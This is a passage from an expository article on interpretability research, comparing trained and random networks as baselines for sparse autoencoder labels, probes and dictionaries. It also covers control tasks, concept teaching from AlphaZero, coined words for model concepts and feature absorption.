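Each autoencoder was trained on 100 million tokens, had 64 dictionary entries for every number in the layer, and used 32 entries per token. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each one. A 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, an open language model, wrote the labels and judged them by fuzzing, the test with highlighted tokens. The score was the probability that the judge would rank a random correct case above a random incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

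In the largest model, the trained network's scores overlapped with those of the three random networks, while the noise control's scores stayed near 0.5. Detection, the test that uses whole passages, gave similar results. The pattern also held when Heap and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary and, for two of the smaller models, trained the autoencoders on ten times as much text. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations were broadly similar for trained and random networks.

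The noise control rules out the simplest explanation, that the judge approves of any label, so the labels for the random networks were predicting something real.

### A feature for "Stark"

In the published examples, these labels were predicting activity on text that shared a spelling. In a network that had not yet begun training, the three examples that activated one feature most strongly all contained the word "papers", in passages about abrasive papers, proofreading and vehicle documents. In a network with random weights throughout, another feature was active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama labelled this feature "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something", which describes a shared meaning rather than the shared spelling.

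Random networks have such features because they transform their input without erasing it. Suppose the embeddings $x$ are a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, like the activations an autoencoder is meant to describe. Multiplying them by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z.$$

The strengths $z$ stay the same. Only the dictionary changes, from $D$ to $WD$, and an autoencoder can learn $WD$ as it would have learned $D$.

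The toy layer from the first section, in which $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ had a strength of 5, illustrates this. Suppose the random matrix turns any pair $(a, b)$ into $(2a - b,\ a + b)$. It turns $d_3$ into $(0.4, 1.4)$, and the activations $5d_3 = (3, 4)$ into $(2, 7)$, which is five times the new direction. The new direction therefore responds to "blue" in the output if $d_3$ did in the input.

Real networks also have nonlinear steps, which this argument doesn't cover. Heap and colleagues therefore passed artificial sparse data through small random networks with such a step. The outputs had sparse structure whether the input was this data or unstructured noise, with only a small difference between the two. Some of the structure may come from the network's architecture rather than the text. They leave open how much each contributes in language models.

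### What training changed

Heap and colleagues expected trained networks to have more abstract features, so they also measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. If $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of a feature's total activation in its strongest examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A feature active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and a feature equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3.

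Average entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks, so features became less tied to single tokens. It generally stayed lower in the random networks, and their features did not become more complex from layer to layer. The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction. But in the largest model, only the trained network had features that were active on many tokens and had accurate labels. In the random networks, labels tended to become less accurate as features covered more tokens.

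An average label score can hide a difference between a trained network and a random one. Suppose 100 features from a random network all respond to single tokens, and their labels score 0.85. In the trained network, 70 features do the same, while 30 respond to broader themes and have labels that score 0.75. The trained network's average is lower, at 0.82, even though only it has features for themes.

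The gap in label scores was wider in small models, where the random networks scored relatively low. Dictionary size may partly explain this. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the autoencoders had about 33,000 entries for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. Only the larger dictionary could give every token its own entry, and single-token features are easy to label. Heap and colleagues similarly speculate that features become more specific as autoencoders grow.

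*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a follow-up on the Pythia model with one billion weights. Label scores, measured by detection, were again only slightly higher for the trained network than for the untrained one. The trained network did clearly better on tests that named the concepts in advance. One of these tests classifies new texts using only the few features that best identify a concept, such as a profession in a short biography. Another removes gender-related features from a biased classifier and checks whether the classifier then recognises professions better.

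Probes that could use all the activations were 94% accurate on the trained network and 84% on the untrained one. An untrained network therefore passes on enough information about the words for a probe to do quite well, so reporting only the 94% would greatly overstate the effect of training.

Heap and colleagues tested one family of models using one collection of text. They claim that a high average label score is not evidence that autoencoders find anything beyond what a random network contains. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more.

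### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, activity at some points in the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many points without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some appeared predictive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls it a "dead salmon" when an analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its first example is a copy of BERT with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and found the main directions of variation in each layer. Some of these directions correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. About one in 20 would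 do so by chance, and a correction for multiple comparisons should remove them.

A probe trained on the same random activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. This result is harder to dismiss because the averaged activations still contain information about the words in the sentence, and a word like "awful" is strong evidence of a review's sentiment.

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many random copies of the network. If $T$ is the trained network's score and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the scores of $B$ random copies, the p-value is

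$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random copies do at least as well as the trained network, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 copies, the lowest possible $p$ is 1/21, which is just below 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

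In the third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The random copies kept the trained embeddings, so the test measured what the later layers added. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The later layers therefore appear to add some geographic information to what the embeddings contain, but if the probes had been compared only with guessing, all of the information would have seemed to come from the later layers.

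The film-review result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. If a probe can succeed by detecting words like "awful", a trained network has little room to do better than an untrained one. A more informative test would use phrases such as "not bad at all", whose meaning depends on how the words combine.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

Comparison with a random network reveals only some of the errors researchers make. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of error, which the table illustrates with a claim about "blue".

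| Problem | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The match with "blue" disappears on new text or in a second run | More data, repeated runs, corrections for multiple comparisons |
| Poor fit | The best available feature still predicts blue badly | Reporting the remaining error and trying other kinds of explanation |
| Several equally good explanations | Either of two features could account for the model's answers about blue | Experiments on which the explanations disagree |
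| A measurement that does not address the claim | A probe can read "blue" from the activations, and the researcher concludes that the network learned the concept | A baseline, such as a random network, that separates the measurement from the claim |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats having several equally good explanations as the deepest problem, and gives a minimal example. A network receives an input of 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that A alone gives the right output every time, and concludes that A is the mechanism. Another researcher switches off A and concludes the same about B.

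Both explanations fit the real network perfectly, so beating a random network would not show whether either is correct. To test them, the researchers need to set A to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which an explanation based only on B cannot predict. Doing the same with B rules out the explanation based only on A. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal duplicates like A and B.

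### When the label is true anyway

The salmon comparison can also mislead. The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, so the apparent matches were false and would probably have vanished in a second scan. The random network's feature for "papers" is real and will also respond to "papers" in new text. Its label and score can both be correct, but it is a mistake to infer from them that the network learned the concept.

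Heap and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a random network still performs a basic kind of computation, which an autoencoder may describe faithfully. Research on images supports this point. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) cites earlier findings that some image networks extract useful features without training.

A feature that also appears in random networks may still matter to a trained one. A language model has to represent the current word, and it might use a "papers" feature in many of its calculations. Only an intervention on the feature could show whether it does. Finding the same feature in random networks is therefore little reason to discard it, but it does mean that a high label score can't be taken as evidence of learning. This matters most for labels such as "reasoning" or "deception", which imply that the network has learned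 more than sensitivity to certain words.

### Concepts that are not in the input

Random networks do much worse when a concept can't be identified from individual tokens. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained autoencoders on Othello-GPT and on a similar model that had learned chess from lists of moves. A move such as "Nf3" puts a knight on f3, but the network has to compute from the moves that follow whether the knight is still there ten moves later.

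The researchers used two scores, coverage and reconstruction. For coverage, they found the feature with the best F1 score for each combination of piece and square, then averaged these scores. For reconstruction, they used only features that had been at least 95% precise on a separate set of games, and measured how well those features recovered the whole board.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
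|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random networks keep some coverage because loose overlap raises that score. For example, a feature active in every position would have an F1 of 0.5 for anything true in a third of positions. Reconstruction requires precise features, and the random networks have almost none.

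Heap and colleagues suggest another reason for the contrast with language. Many concepts in language are rare and closely tied to particular words, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. Either way, a large gap in chess doesn't guarantee one in language, where a label that only names a word can often succeed.

Heap and colleagues note that in 2023 Anthropic researchers found clearly different label scores for trained and random versions of a one-layer language model. Many of the random version's features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. This is consistent with Heap and colleagues' own finding that the gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smaller Pythia models.

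Even on the chess test, features can score well by tracking something simpler than the board. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that reconstruction reached 0.52 at an early layer of the chess model when pieces on their starting squares were included, although probes find little information about the board at that layer. Early in a game, most pieces haven't moved, so a feature that only tracks the move number could predict with high precision that the white king is on its starting square. To test whether a network tracks the game, researchers have to score moved pieces separately from unmoved ones.

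## Comparison with random dictionaries and random labels

Comparing a trained network with a random one shows how much of a score comes from training. The autoencoder, the probe and the sheer number of features can also produce a good score, so researchers test for these effects by keeping the trained network and randomising another part of the analysis.

| What is random | What stays intact | Question |
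|---|---|---|
| The dictionary's directions | The autoencoder still learns when each feature is active | Do these particular directions matter? |
| The pattern of when each feature is active | The autoencoder still learns the directions | Did training teach the features when to be active? |
| The axes of a layer, which the researcher rotates | All the information in the layer | Are single neurons special, or would any directions do? |
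| The concept labels | The activations and the type of probe | Could the probe have learned any labels at all? |

### Good reconstruction with most features missing

A trained dictionary needs to be compared with a random one because an autoencoder can reproduce activations well, using only a few entries at a time, without having found the right entries. In the artificial-data test by Korznikov and colleagues that mixed common and rare directions, three designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions but accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, the same as the design that recovered 43%.

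The frequencies explain how this can happen. The most common directions appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The range covers 4.3 factors of ten, so the most common 8% of directions occupy the top 0.34 of a factor of ten, down to 45% of the highest frequency. On such a scale, the share of all activity that comes from directions more common than $q$ is approximately

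$$1 - \frac{q}{q_{\max}} = 1 - 0.45 = 0.55.$$

An autoencoder could therefore find only the most common 8% of directions and still account for more than half of the variation. The three weaker designs recovered almost only common directions. If a model rarely represents deception, a dictionary could miss it without losing much accuracy.

The best design, TopK, uses a fixed number of entries for every input, while the others let the number vary. Korznikov and colleagues think this stricter limit explains its success. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, whose artificial features are correlated. But on a real language model, TopK had no such advantage over its own partly random versions.

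### Freezing half of the autoencoder

Nobody knows the true directions in a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions that could learn only in part. Besides its dictionary $D$, an autoencoder has an encoder, a set of weights $W$ that calculates the strengths of the features from the activations:

$$z = f(Wh + b).$$

The function $f$ sets most strengths to zero. The encoder determines which texts activate a feature, and the dictionary determines what the feature contributes to the reconstruction. Training normally adjusts both. The frozen dictionary baseline keeps the directions in $D$ at their random starting values. The frozen encoder baseline keeps $W$ random while the activation thresholds and the dictionary learn. In the softly frozen dictionary baseline, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8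 with its random start.

The researchers trained all versions on 500 million tokens of web text, using activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. They then compared the features on three tests besides reconstruction:

- **Labels.** GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features and scored the labels by detection, on 50 passages that activated each feature and 50 random ones that didn't.
- **Probing.** The researchers picked the single feature that best indicated a concept, such as a positive review, and used it to classify new texts.
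- **Editing.** They replaced some feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score is the average of success at changing one fact and at preserving the others.

In the main comparison, the random baseline scored 0.87 on labels against 0.90 for the trained dictionary, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. These baseline scores do not all belong to one random dictionary that nearly matches a trained one on all three measures, as the results for one design on the earlier Gemma layer show.

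| Version | Variation accounted for | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Softly frozen dictionary | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen dictionary | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen dictionary, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the softly frozen one. Choosing the best baseline for each test makes the baselines look stronger overall than any one of them is.

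The frozen dictionary is also a weak null for labels and probing, because both tests depend on when a feature is active. The encoder determines this, and in this baseline the encoder is trained freely. The frozen encoder is a better null for these tests. Only about 30% of its features had labels that scored above 0.7, while the trained features averaged 0.90. Training therefore clearly improved the labels, although the softly frozen version reached 0.88.

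In the editing test, an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve everything it should but alter nothing it should. The frozen dictionary scored 0.55, barely above that. On the other two layers, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the baselines' similar scores there are weak evidence about whether training helps.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds. The trained versions were significantly better on reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. With only three runs per version, the lack of a significant difference is poor evidence that two versions perform equally well.

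Their main conclusion still holds. An autoencoder can score well on these tests when training has changed its directions little or not at all, so a high score doesn't show that it found the network's own features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

### How random is a softly frozen dictionary?

A minimum similarity of 0.8 leaves a direction more freedom than it may seem to. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of exactly 0.8 to its start has a component of 0.8 along the start and one of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ at right angles to it. Training can point the second component anywhere. If an entry starts with a similarity of $s$ to some direction that the network uses, it can move until the similarity is

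$$0.8\,s + 0.6\sqrt{1-s^2}.$$

Two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. In a random dictionary of the size used on Gemma, the entry closest to a given direction starts with a similarity of about 0.09, so it can reach 0.67. Each entry can lean towards only one such direction, but the dictionary has 73,728 entries.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any entry can align exactly with a given direction is below 1 in $10^{315}$. This rules out exact alignment, but a softly frozen entry can still learn a rough approximation of the direction. They also tried stricter limits and describe the probing and editing scores as largely stable. Including the fully frozen dictionary, which starts from the same kind of random directions, makes the comparison more complete.

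| Minimum similarity to start | Highest similarity to a given direction | Variation accounted for | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Probing scores hardly depend on how far the directions can move, which supports the paper's argument. Editing scores fall as the limit on movement tightens, and most of the fall comes when the directions can't move at all. The softly frozen dictionary's success at editing is therefore evidence that approximate directions are good enough for the test, not that random ones are.

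The best reason to use the softly frozen version is that ordinary training may behave like it at first. In one run, an autoencoder accounted for 80% of the variation after 5% of its training, when most of its directions were still close to their starting points. By the end of training, it accounted for 86%.

Even a fully frozen dictionary can contain information about the network. The frozen dictionary accounted for 57% of the variation when its random directions were drawn to follow the spread of real activations, but only 43% when they were drawn evenly from all possible directions. Researchers who report a "random" baseline should therefore say how they drew it.

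### Rotating the axes

A researcher who finds concepts in single neurons can ask whether other directions in the same layer would match concepts just as well. Network Dissection tested this by rotating the layer's representation. Earlier work had suggested that random combinations of neurons were as interpretable as the neurons themselves. If so, the rotation should change which concepts appear but leave their number about the same.

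Bau and colleagues rotated the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image network they had trained to recognise scenes. The number of distinct detectors fell gradually as they applied more of the rotation, and the full rotation reduced it by 80%.

A rotation removes no information, because the next layer could reverse it exactly. Suppose one neuron has a value of 1 on blue things and another has a value of 1 on dogs. After a 45-degree rotation, the first new axis has a value of 0.71 on both, and the second has 0.71 on dogs and −0.71 on blue things. Neither axis is high only on blue things, although a linear probe could still identify them perfectly. The second axis still works as a dog detector, so some detectors can survive a rotation by luck.

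The test supports the claim that the network's own neurons are unusually well aligned with the listed concepts, but it can't show that any particular label is accurate. It also isn't a useful null comparison for sparse autoencoders, because they learn their own directions. If the layer is rotated, an autoencoder can learn a dictionary rotated the same way, which leaves every feature's strength unchanged.

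### Giving a probe random labels

Probes need a different null, because a probe can learn a task that the network never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on probes for parts of speech. They assigned each word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and trained the same type of probe to predict it. For example, "blue" might always count as a verb and "door" as a preposition. These tags have no grammatical basis, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

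They used activations from ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the large neural network probe does almost as well on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could memorise the real tags too. Making the neural network probe smaller reduced this problem with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most popular method of restraining probes, did not reliably help.

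Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but it was less selective on the first (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

That explanation also points to a weakness of the method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper argues that activations can contain the information needed for the random task, since each random tag depends only on the word. Success on random tags may reflect the activations as well as the probe. A small gap between real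 and random scores leaves the original result unproven, but it doesn't show that the network lacks the concept.

The labels can also be shuffled across examples, so that a word doesn't always keep the same label. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographic knowledge, shuffled the correct answers among the examples, trained the probe on the result, and averaged ten repetitions. This control is easier to beat because the probe has no word-by-word rule to memorise. The study also measured how much lower the real probe's error is, as a share of the control's error. By that measure, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe has 90% less error than its control (2.8% compared with 28.8%), and the large neural network has 63% less.

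The best way to shuffle labels depends on which shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model's hidden state from a chain of reasoning would work when transplanted. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could succeed by recognising position alone. One control measured how well probes could exploit position by giving all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved the advantage of early states but removed any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes scored higher than this second control, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. If the researchers had shuffled labels across all positions, they couldn't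 have separated this result from the effect of position.

### Scores that separate trained from untrained dictionaries

Random baselines also show which scores are worth using. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores on trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations. It used two image models and two human-labelled image collections, one with 312 bird attributes and one with 80 kinds of object.

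To compute their matching score, they found up to three features that together best cover each concept, then averaged the F1 scores. For their other score, they used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a solid or a striped belly. Suppose the features matched to "striped" switch on in 60% of pairs when the stripes appear, and the features matched to "solid" switch off in 50%. If none change in the wrong direction, the score is $0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1$, out of a possible 2.

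With image activations from CLIP, one of the two models, the matching score was clearly lower for the untrained autoencoder and for random activations, and the image-pair score fell almost to zero. Three existing scores were less reliable. One hardly distinguished the conditions, another distinguished them on only one collection, and the third was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

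This is consistent with the results on frozen dictionaries. The untrained autoencoder was easier to beat than one with half its weights trained. The concepts were also fixed in advance, whereas a label written afterwards can be fitted to whatever a feature does. A more demanding test would apply the new scores to partly frozen autoencoders.

The untrained autoencoder's matching score rose steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 entries, because a larger dictionary contains more chance matches. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size. Even the corrected score could be misleading. For TopK autoencoders on birds, it kept rising up to 2,048 entries, while the image-pair score, which measures how reliably features respond when the attribute itself changes, peaked early and then fell sharply.

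The features weren't perfectly selective either. When an edit didn't change an attribute of the bird, the features matched to that attribute still switched on or off about 21% of the time.

### One result, two baselines

A result can look like a gain or a loss depending on the baseline. *RumiFold* trained a language model to predict protein structures, then trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on the internal values the model uses to answer questions about a protein. The paper compared the features with more than 9,000 concepts from Swiss-Prot. A feature received a label only if it predicted a concept on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did.

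By this rule, 13.7% of the trained dictionary's features received a label, compared with 1.1% in an untrained dictionary. If chance matches are equally common in both, they account for about 8% of the trained dictionary's labelled features. The remaining labelled features are good evidence that the trained features reflect real biological information.

But the language model receives its protein data from ESM-C, a separate protein model that had already learned a great deal. An autoencoder trained on this input had labels for 21.3% of its features. The result is therefore 12.6 points higher than for the untrained dictionary but 7.6 points lower than for the input. The untrained dictionary is the right comparison for the claim that the labels aren't due to chance, but the claim that learning to fold proteins added something should be tested against the input.

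The share of labelled features may be a poor measure of what folding added, because most labelled features in the input detect whole families of proteins. *RumiFold* also counts how many concepts have a feature of their own. For active sites, where an enzyme carries out its reaction, the model had such features for 19 of 69 concepts, and the input had them for 7. This suggests the model reorganised the information around functional sites. The evidence would be stronger with the same count for an untrained dictionary, which the paper doesn't give.

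### Choosing a null and reporting the gap

One of the trained autoencoder designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested had a probing accuracy of 0.806 on the later Gemma layer. Guessing would give 0.5, so the result looks like strong evidence that training gives an autoencoder single features that pick out concepts.

Her claim is about when features are active, so she needs a null in which those patterns are random, such as the frozen encoder. She also has to pick its best feature for each concept from a dictionary of the same size, so that both versions benefit equally from the large search. The frozen version scores 0.722, which is 0.084 below the trained one, and that gap is due to training. Most of the trained version's margin over guessing, 0.222 of 0.306, didn't require trained activation patterns.

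The scores varied between the three runs of each version, with standard deviations of 0.032 and 0.026. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.032^2 + 0.026^2}{3}} \approx 0.024.$$

With so few runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors to each side instead of the usual two, so the interval for the gap runs from about 0.02 to 0.15. If she had used the softly frozen dictionary as her null, its score of 0.758 would have given a gap of 0.048 and an interval from −0.03 to 0.13, which includes zero. She has to choose the null that fits her claim before she sees which one gives the better result.

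The interval covers only the variation between runs, not whether the gap would be similar for other concepts or networks. The same comparison gave gaps of 0.083 on the earlier Gemma layer and 0.053 on Llama, which is reassuring. The test can also be noisy. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that two of the tests in SAEBench shouldn't be used to evaluate autoencoders. One is the test that removes gender-related features from a biased classifier, on which trained networks had seemed to do clearly better than untrained ones. The other tests also varied more than researchers had assumed when repeated on the same autoencoder.

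The researcher could report how much more accurate trained features were than features with random activation patterns, instead of reporting an accuracy of 0.81. For example, the gap might be 0.08, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.15 across three runs, and range from 0.05 to 0.08 across the three layers tested.

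## Features that fit no label

Most features in a large dictionary match nothing on the researcher's list of concepts. Even in InterPLM's best layer, three quarters of the features had no match, and in *RumiFold* 86% had none. Readers can't tell how many features went unmatched if a paper reports its matches without the total. Suppose two dictionaries each have 1,000 features that match a concept, but one has 2,000 features in total and the other has 50,000. "We found 1,000 interpretable features" is true of both, although the labels cover half of the first dictionary and 2% of the second.

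The matched features are also an unrepresentative sample, because they were selected for resembling human concepts. A researcher who studies only these features will tend to conclude that the network represents the world much as people do. Some features are active far more often than others, so the labelled 2% might account for a third of all activity, or for almost none. A complete report would give both the percentage of features that are labelled and the percentage of activity they account for.

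Features can lack a label for several reasons, which call for different tests.

| Kind of feature | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A known concept missing from the list | Gemstones, when the list has only colours | Write a label and score it on new text |
| A coherent pattern with no human word | A kind of chess plan that people don't use | Show examples to a person or another network, then test them on new cases |
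| A fragment or mixture made by the dictionary | Words starting with S, except "short" | Change the dictionary's size or sparsity and see whether fragments join or mixtures divide |
| Part of a structure that no single feature can hold | One slice of a circle of weekdays | Study similar features as a group and intervene on the whole group |
| Noise | A direction that reflects one training run | Retrain from a different random start and compare with a random dictionary |

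### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can sometimes learn a pattern that has no name. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* tested this with concepts taken from AlphaZero, which explores many continuations before choosing a move. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones, and looked for a direction along which the network's activations were higher at every step of the preferred one. They used only positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

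This search needs no list of concepts, but it can find a direction for almost any pair of continuations, so the researchers filtered the candidates. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept, then checked whether it chose the full version's moves in other such positions. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the remainder because directions typical of human games described those concepts about as well as directions typical of AlphaZero's games, which left about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

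Four grandmasters then each solved 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept. After studying AlphaZero's solutions to these puzzles, they solved new ones based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group of players who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, so the grandmasters may have learned to expect unusual moves in general, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The experiment with the weaker network is better evidence that the concepts themselves can be taught, because it included that comparison.

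One of the concepts has no single human word and would not have been on any list of chess concepts, but it can be described in a paragraph of ordinary chess language. AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where it provoked a pawn advance, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster would have chosen immediately. The advanced pawn left a weakness that would make a later queen sacrifice work. Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses, but the researchers thought the planned sacrifice might be new.

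### New words for a model's concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining words for such concepts, partly to reduce confirmation bias. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", whose activity correlated with whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and his co-authors would call its concept "sentiment$_M$", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways researchers don't yet understand.

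They also taught Gemma new words by adding each one to its vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents it. Each training example had a prompt containing the word, a preferred response and a rejected one. One word stood for responses that Gemma itself would score highly. For this word, the researchers had Gemma score several of its own responses to each prompt, and used the highest-scoring as the preferred response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. After training, Gemma scored its responses 3.8 out of 5 on average when the prompt asked for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not" good ones. The model refused when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good. It had often given refusals its lowest scores, so "not good" in this sense differed from what most people would mean by a bad recipe.

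Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in ordinary words may exist for any concept, but argue that people can't easily reason with a concept if they have to repeat a paragraph every time they mention it. A new word also avoids suggesting a false resemblance. It doesn't explain the concept, though, and this particular word captures a pattern in Gemma's scores, not the meaning of any one feature. To name an unlabelled feature this way, a researcher could train the word on pairs of responses, with the feature strongly active in one and weakly active in the other.

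In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe the new words they had learned. To check a description, the researchers put it into a prompt and measured whether it produced the intended behaviour. Some descriptions contained what the researchers call "machine-only synonyms", words that seemed unrelated to the concept but affected the model in a similar way. A description can therefore pass this test without helping a person understand the concept.

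### Splitting and absorption

Some features are hard to label because the autoencoder has split or combined concepts in an odd way. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using the first letters of words, because anyone can check the right answer. They mainly used Gemma-2-2B and a large public collection of autoencoders for it.

In feature splitting, several features divide up a concept. One dictionary had separate features for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". If each covers half of the L words and nothing else, each has an F1 of 0.67 for "starts with L", but together they score 1.0. Splitting does little harm here, since both features have clear labels. Chanin and colleagues detect splitting by adding features to a probe one at a time and checking whether F1 rises by more than 0.03.

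Absorption is harder to notice. Another dictionary had a feature that seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that part, suppressing the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The "short" feature was therefore representing the first letter in place of the "starts with S" feature.

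The penalty on total strength explains why this happens. Suppose $s$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ is the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activations for "short" are $s + w$. A dictionary with the entries $s$ and $w$ needs a strength of 1 on each, or 2 in total. If the second entry is a combination of the two directions instead, a single term is enough:

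$$s + w = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{s+w}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The total strength falls to 1.41, and the reconstruction is still exact. Other S words still need only $s$, so absorption lowers the loss on "short" without raising it elsewhere. This works only because "short" always starts with S. If $w$ sometimes appeared without $s$, the autoencoder would have to subtract $s$ from the combined entry, which it can't do because strengths can't be negative.

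Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The resulting exceptions look arbitrary and don't show up in a feature's strongest examples. A loose threshold also hides them. For instance, *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a feature as representing a first letter if its F1 is above 0.4, which a feature with perfect precision can exceed while missing almost three quarters of the words.

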